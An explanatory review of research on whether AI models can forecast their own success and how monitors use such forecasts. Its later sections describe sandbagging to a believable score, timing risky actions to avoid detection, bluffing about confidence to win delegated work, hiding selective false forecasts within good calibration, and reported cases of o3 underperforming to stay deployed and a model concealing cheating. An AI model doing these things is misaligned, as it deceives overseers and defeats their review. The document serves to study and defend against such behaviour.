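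A high AUROC doesn't show that a warning comes early enough to be useful. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure with a clear starting point, where a model starts repeating itself and continues until it runs out of tokens. A rule that fires only when a response reaches the maximum length has an almost perfect AUROC on this task but gives no advance warning.

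They therefore set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set raised an alarm, then measured when the first alarm came. It typically came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began in Apertus and Llama, but after it began in Mistral. In Apertus, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 whichever layer it read, but at the best layer it flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the failure as at the worst. Anyone choosing a monitor to stop a model before it acts should compare monitors on their timing at a fixed rate of false alarms.

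### Does the forecast have to come from the model?

A model that wanted to avoid review could deliberately misreport its chances. A separate predictor would not have that motive, and it may be at least as accurate as the model.

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained separate models to read one finished run of a reasoning model and predict its behavior in other runs. These forecasters predicted how often the model would give the same answer if it ran again, and how much its answer depended on each part of the prompt. To get the true values, the researchers ran the reasoning model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version with a part removed. The forecaster starts as a copy of the reasoning model and is trained further to make its prediction in one pass over the text.

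The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual values for Qwen3.5-2B.

| Reader of the run | Same answer again | Dependence on parts of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of the two large models. In a further test, another reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, read its own run and tried to make the same predictions. It did worse than both the trained forecaster and the two large models, so at least in this test, predicting its own run gave the model no advantage without training to make these predictions.

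Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information that ordinary reading misses. Their tests support this for the first task, where removing the reasoning and keeping only the prompt and answer lowered the correlation for OLMo from 0.568 to 0.316. For the second task, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the prompt and answer contained nearly all the information.

Starting the forecaster from the reasoning model's own weights also helped, but the alternative in that test was starting from random weights, so a different trained model might have done as well. The forecaster requires access to the reasoning model's weights, so customers who can use the model only through its developer's service could not build one. It predicts the results of other runs, not whether the current answer is right.

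Outside predictors also do well at predicting correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a predictor trained on many models' past answers was more accurate than both models trained to predict their own correctness and the stated confidence of much larger models. Ashuach and colleagues found that even an embedding model, which turns text into numbers and never answers questions, predicted success in mathematics about as well as the target model's own activations. The target's activations had an advantage only on some factual questions.

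Internal and external monitors can also complement each other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence in which a linear probe inside the model screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with an outside classifier. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the combination works better than either part alone because they make partly different mistakes. The second stage flags only 0.05% of traffic, so it clears more than 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges. The first check, which takes little compute, can therefore raise many false alarms that would be unmanageable if a person had to review each one.

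Anthropic researchers caution on the company's alignment blog that probes might also be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, because a probe is part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### What the model's own statement adds

A stated self-forecast needs neither access to weights nor a record of past results, and it can cover new kinds of task. It can also come with a reason. In the programming task where a solution depended on the exact name of a setting, the 45% forecast pointed to missing information that a person could have supplied before the work began. A probe's score of 0.45 would not have shown what was missing.

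The confidence a system states at the end of a task can also be good enough to affect how much human review it needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit patient records, for example to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The systems rated their confidence in each verdict, so the least certain cases could go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were similarly accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. But to reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

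That difference would matter a lot to a hospital, and accuracy alone doesn't show it. The amounts of review are surprisingly large, though. Perfect reviewers who checked 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases at random would have raised accuracy to about 83%. The calculation behind the amounts presumably allows for reviewers' own mistakes, sampling error or both.

A self-forecast can also be useful without being accurate, as long as its errors are consistent. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, researchers ask a model follow-up questions and train a simple outside predictor on the probabilities of its responses to estimate whether its original answer was correct. The predictor can learn how often a particular model is right when it gives a reply of 90%. It could similarly correct for models' tendency to describe their own conduct too favourably.

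An operator should therefore compare an outside predictor that has the self-forecast with the same predictor without it. If the 200 checks find 100 failures without the self-forecast and 110 with it, the self-forecast is worth asking for. If they find 100 either way, it adds nothing to what the predictor already had, however sensible it sounds.

### When the tasks change

A trained predictor learns only from past tasks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful requests, and tested them on another collection, Aegis. They then kept the probes and retrained only the small classifier that uses the shape of the curve. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

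| Model | Familiar requests | New requests | New requests, curve classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 72.0 | 90.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.8 | 73.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 86.2 | 30.7 | 93.3 |

Gemma's score of 30.7 is worse than guessing, so reviewers who relied on that probe would have checked mainly safe responses. Reversing the probe's ranking would have given 69.3, so part of the recovery came from learning that the ranking had flipped. In mathematics, a curve classifier trained on MATH lost 18.7 points when applied to GSM8K, while one trained on GSM8K lost 3.3 points when applied to MATH.

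The external forecasters also did poorly on new datasets. When Levy and colleagues trained one on two datasets and tested it on a third, the correlation between its predictions and how often OLMo repeated an answer was between 0.005 and 0.242. After up to 600 steps of further training on the new dataset, the correlation rose to between 0.193 and 0.539. Simpler forecasts can work better on new data. When Ashok and May used probes to replace the written reasoning on unfamiliar classification datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

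Self-forecasts don't depend on a separately trained part that could go out of date, but they may stay too high when failures become more common. In tests by Suvarna and colleagues, a weak model gave itself nearly as high a chance of success as a strong one did, even though it failed far more often. If forecasts also fall this little when tasks get harder, a rule such as "review everything below 70%" will miss more and more failures. Reviewing the answers with the lowest forecasts avoids a fixed threshold, but it helps only if lower forecasts still indicate a higher chance of failure on the harder tasks.

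A rise in failures can overload reviewers even if the forecast's error rates don't change. If 400 of the 1,000 tasks now fail, the forecast from the first example flags 200 failures and 75 successes. With time to check only 200 of the 275 flagged tasks, reviewers will find about 145 failures and leave about 255 undetected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it.

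Reviewers who see only flagged tasks can't tell when the forecast has stopped working, because they never see the failures it misses. To find out, they can also check some unflagged tasks chosen at random. In the original example, if they check 180 flagged tasks and 20 unflagged ones, they will find about 93 failures instead of 100. Twenty checks from a single batch are too few to measure the rate of missed failures, but ten batches provide 200, enough to notice if that rate doubles. The same checks also provide new cases for recalibrating the forecast.

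Random checks may also help reviewers keep their skills. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that automation can leave people with only the rare and difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle them. A reviewer who regularly sees ordinary, successful work has a better idea of what a failure looks like.

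## How accurate forecasts could serve a model's own strategy

Forecasts that help reviewers choose which tasks to check could also help a model whose aims differ from theirs. Suppose a model aims to stay in use, or to gain money or permissions, and its developers would stop it if they knew. If it can predict its own performance, it can underperform on a test by a chosen amount, delay a risky action until it is likely to succeed, or exaggerate its confidence only where that serves its aims. Better self-prediction would make any model with such aims more effective and harder to catch, though this argument doesn't assume that current models have them.

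### Aiming for a low score

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers may withhold or retrain a model that scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, so a model with the goal of being released could benefit from scoring lower. But if it scores far too low, people may become suspicious.

In *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?*, a companion to their paper on programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues argue that hitting a believable score takes self-knowledge. Suppose a model aims for 50 correct answers out of 100. It believes it can solve 80 of the questions, but it can solve only 60 of them. If it makes a real attempt at 50 of the 80, chosen at random, it will score on average

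50 × 60/80 = 37.5.

The shortfall of 12 or 13 points could expose the model. A model that knew which 60 questions it could solve could hit its target by attempting 50 of them. Even a model that knew only that a quarter of its attempts would fail could make 67 attempts and score about 50. Hitting a target therefore depends mainly on calibration, and much less on the ability to rank questions.

Barkan and colleagues simulated this using models' forecasts for short coding problems. They set the target at GPT-4.1's score and assumed that any score below that of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested, would raise an alarm. Every model would have raised it. Claude Opus 4, for example, would have scored well below GPT-4o-mini. When each model instead aimed for 70% of its own true score, the newer Claude models came closer to the target than the older ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed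 no such trend.

Only the forecasts in this simulation were real; no model chose to underperform. The shortfall disappears on a test the model can solve completely, because the model is then right to believe it can solve everything. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators use tests with some extremely hard questions. Even then, overconfidence would offer only temporary protection, because a model could learn from its training data or its own record that its forecasts are too high, and lower them.

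In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can hit a performance target on request by telling them to answer four-option questions at a given percentage of their normal ability. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
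| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% |

The two larger models could solve nearly every question, so these misses came from difficulty carrying out the plan rather than from overconfidence. If a model considers each question separately, it may take a target of 60% to mean that it should probably answer correctly and a target of 40% to mean that it probably shouldn't. That would produce a sudden drop like this one. The result may depend on the instructions, since Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models hit targets fairly accurately on tests they could solve completely.

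At still lower targets, both large models scored 1.2%, although guessing would have given about 25%. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) interprets such scores using an idea from the psychological assessment of people who fake memory loss. Someone who scores far below chance must know the right answers to avoid them. Small models told to underperform tended instead to favour one answer position, which they could do without knowing the right answers.

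### Choosing when to take a risk

Self-knowledge also helps an agent that can wait. Suppose it meets one opportunity after another and may attempt or pass up each. A success wins it the prize, and a failure that someone notices ends its chances. Let f be the share of opportunities at which it could succeed, a the share of those that it attempts, b the share of the others that it attempts, and d the share of failures that someone notices. If the opportunities keep coming, its chance of eventually succeeding is

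f × a / [f × a + (1 − f) × b × d].

Suppose a model could succeed at one opportunity in ten, and someone notices every failure. If it picks at random, it has a 10% chance of success. If it is twice as likely to attempt an opportunity it can handle as one it can't, its chance rises to 18%. If it is ten times as likely, the chance is 53%, and if it attempts only those it can handle, it is certain to succeed eventually.

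Overconfidence matters much less in this calculation than in the target-score example. A patient agent acts only on its highest forecasts, so those have to be reliable, but the others can be far too high without harming it.

Barkan and colleagues applied a model of this kind to their coding data, treating each problem as an opportunity. Many of the AI models were about twice as likely to succeed as an agent that acted at random. The researchers found no clear advantage for newer models after adjusting for how many problems each model could solve. The estimates are rough because they rest on the problems to which a model gave its highest forecast, usually 50 to 100 and in a few cases fewer than ten. Coding problems are also a poor substitute for risky actions, where an agent would have to judge what other people will notice as well as what it can do.

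In the same data, GPT-4.1 would accept every $1 contract and earn nothing on average if it took its own forecasts at face value. If it used an outside record of its actual results to set a threshold for accepting contracts, it would earn about 10 cents per contract, a fifth of what a perfect forecaster would earn. When nearly all or nearly none of the contracts were within a model's ability, even the best threshold gave it no significant advantage over chance.

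To use its forecasts strategically, a model must also act on them, and current models are easily swayed. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports how often models chose to answer a question themselves rather than delegate it. Language expressing confidence or doubt shifted that rate by a median of 20.6 percentage points in open-weight models, and by more than 60 points in the most extreme cases among models tested through their providers. The questions on which models changed their choice were only weakly related to the ones they could solve unaided. A model this sensitive to tone would often act at the wrong time, whatever its goal.

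### Exaggerating to win work

A model can benefit from a false forecast even if it never hides an ability. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They point out that training on human feedback can encourage manipulation even if nobody designs the agent to deceive.

In each of the game's two rounds, the user has a task worth 1.00 to her. She can complete it herself at a cost of 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10, which it keeps even if it fails. The agent knows its true chance of success, 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and reports one of those two numbers. If the chance of success is p, delegating earns her p − 0.10 on average and doing the task herself earns her 0.50, so she should delegate only if p is above 0.60.

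The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of tasks are easy for it) or weak (only 20% are). She learns from its successes and failures, which she sees only when she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, so a strategic agent could gain by reporting dishonestly. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after an 85% report to bad luck. The agent could then claim 85% on a hard task without hurting its reputation.

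What restrains the agent is the next fee. Suppose one failure would lose it the second job, whereas an honest report of 15% would secure that job. If the agent gives weight δ to the current round and 1 − δ to the next, a bluff gains it δ × 0.10 now. With a probability of 0.85 it fails and loses (1 − δ) × 0.10 later. Bluffing on every hard task pays if

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

which means a δ above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. But if the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it should bluff on every hard task, however patient it is. More trust can therefore lead to more exaggeration.

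The theory also allows for an agent that understates its chances of success, since a user who turns it down never sees it fail. Understating can benefit the agent only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest, because otherwise a low report is too strong a sign that the task is hard.

### A model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to GPT-OSS-120B and told it its true chance of success, so any false report was a choice rather than a misjudgement. In about 4,000 trials covering 100 combinations of user beliefs and values of δ, the model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks and a 15% chance on fewer than 2% of the easy ones.

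The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was to bluff every time, it did so 72% of the time. One reason was that it underestimated the user's trust. When she would certainly have delegated after a high report, it estimated the chance at 68% on average. The bluffing rate also depended on the wording of the prompt, rising as high as 86% with other wordings.

The experiment shows that a model can use knowledge of its own chances to make false reports that raise its payoff. It is weak evidence that a model would do so unasked, because the prompt told the model that it was the strategic type, that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff.

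In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence, once with a plain prompt and once as the agent in the game. The averages cover 1,088 pairs of replies.

| | Plain prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence in right answers minus confidence in wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
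| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from the model getting more answers wrong, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The smaller difference in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence that the game made the confidence reports less informative. The model gave its answer and its confidence in the same reply, so it was judging an answer it had just given rather than forecasting one.

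In 65% of the cases where the model reported confidence below 60% with the plain prompt, it reported 60% or more in the game. Some of that change might have appeared even if the researchers had used the plain prompt twice, because confidence varies between replies, and questions selected for a low first number will tend to get a higher second one.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the bluffing they measured would harm the user in the two-round game. If she believed every report, she would lose 68% of the benefit she would get from an honest agent. Knowing how often the agent bluffs would recover only 29% of that loss, because she still couldn't tell which of its high reports were true. They assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which they did not test in the experiment.

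### What average calibration can't certify

Bluffing on half of all hard tasks would soon show up in a comparison of forecasts with results. A model that chose its lies carefully would be much harder to expose. Suppose its forecasts are perfectly calibrated on 1,000 tasks, except that it raises 20 of them from 0.3 to 0.9 because it wants nobody to review those tasks. Its average forecast rises by

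20 × (0.9 − 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. If the model succeeds on about 70% of tasks, luck alone moves its success rate over 1,000 tasks by about 1.4 points in a typical sample. An auditor who looked only at the average would have no reason for suspicion. The ranking would hardly suffer either, because only about 14 of the model's 300 or so failures would be among the 20.

Anyone who relied on those 20 forecasts would expect 18 successes and get about six. That difference is far too big to be luck, so an auditor who examined those tasks separately would find it. The hard part is knowing which tasks to examine. An operator can start with the ones where a false forecast would do the most damage or benefit the model most.

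Poor calibration isn't evidence of dishonesty. Nearly every model that forecast its success on programming tasks was overconfident, and most had nothing obvious to gain from it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that calibration is "necessary but not sufficient", because a model that can estimate its chances must also be willing to report them.

A better test of honesty is to keep the task the same and change what the model stands to gain. Arghal and colleagues did this by comparing the plain prompt with the game. If a model's forecast is higher when a fee depends on it than when nothing does, and the gap is larger than the usual variation between replies, lack of self-knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The test fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and answers consistently because of that.

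### How much a model could plan without writing

A person who reads the chain of thought may notice a plan to mislead, but only if the model writes it down. Some of the information such a plan needs is available before the model writes anything. From the activations at the start, a probe can often read the answer the model will give to an easy question, or an estimate of its chance of success. On long serial problems, only the estimate may be available that early.

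To use such an estimate strategically, a model would also have to work out who is judging it, what they expect and what it stands to gain, then choose a response that fits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. They trained the behaviour in directly because future systems may be able to decide when and how to deliberately underperform without a chain of thought. The researchers considered that assumption "likely over-conservative" for the systems of 2025.

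Training can also change how much of its thinking a model writes down. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers studied how often the reasoning model o3 wrote about being graded or monitored. In a test that pressured the model to falsify a log, the share of samples with such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between an intermediate stage of training and release, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or still thought about the grader without writing it down.

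### Has a model done this unprompted?

The same OpenAI work includes a case of apparent sandbagging without an assigned goal. Information in the model's environment indicated that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The released version of o3 took the misaligned action in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at the intermediate stage. The OpenAI researchers conclude that the consequences for its deployment or abilities at least partly motivated the model, but others doubt that the evidence rules out more innocent explanations.

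If o3 did underperform to stay in use, it only had to give a wrong answer to a question it could solve, which doesn't require an accurate forecast of its own ability. The reported results don't show it estimating how many questions it would get right and adjusting its score to look believable.

Other tests don't require the model to forecast anything. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes one in which the prompt tells the model that it has already answered ten questions correctly, that models with more than ten correct answers will lose some of their abilities, and that it must score low on the current question to remain deployed. A model that fails that question may be acting strategically, but the prompt already contains the plan.

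An incident with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview came closer to strategic misreporting. According to *Section 4a* (2026), a summary of part of Anthropic's report on the model, it cheated and then reasoned that its answer shouldn't be "too accurate", since that might expose the cheating. Such attempts to hide forbidden actions occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. The model was managing how capable it appeared, as a sandbagging model does, but it did so to conceal something it had already done. The summary doesn't mention the model predicting how its own reasoning would turn out.

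Motives are hard to establish even when the behaviour is clear. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, investigated several suspicious actions by changing one feature of the situation at a time. DeepSeek R1 appeared to deceive people, but the best explanation was that it acted to stay consistent with earlier behaviour the researchers had written for it. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 often added warnings to a company's email to investors when documents showed that the company's technology helped monitor an ethnic minority. Removing the ethical concerns from those documents reduced the warnings from 65% to 35% of runs, a much larger effect than any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often.

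The same method could test for strategic self-forecasting. Researchers would ask a model for its chances of success on a set of tasks, then vary only the consequences of a high score or a high forecast. A strategic model's failures or exaggerations should appear only when they benefit it. They should also track the model's internal estimate of what it can do, which researchers might read with a probe. No such test has confirmed strategic behavior in any of the incidents described here.
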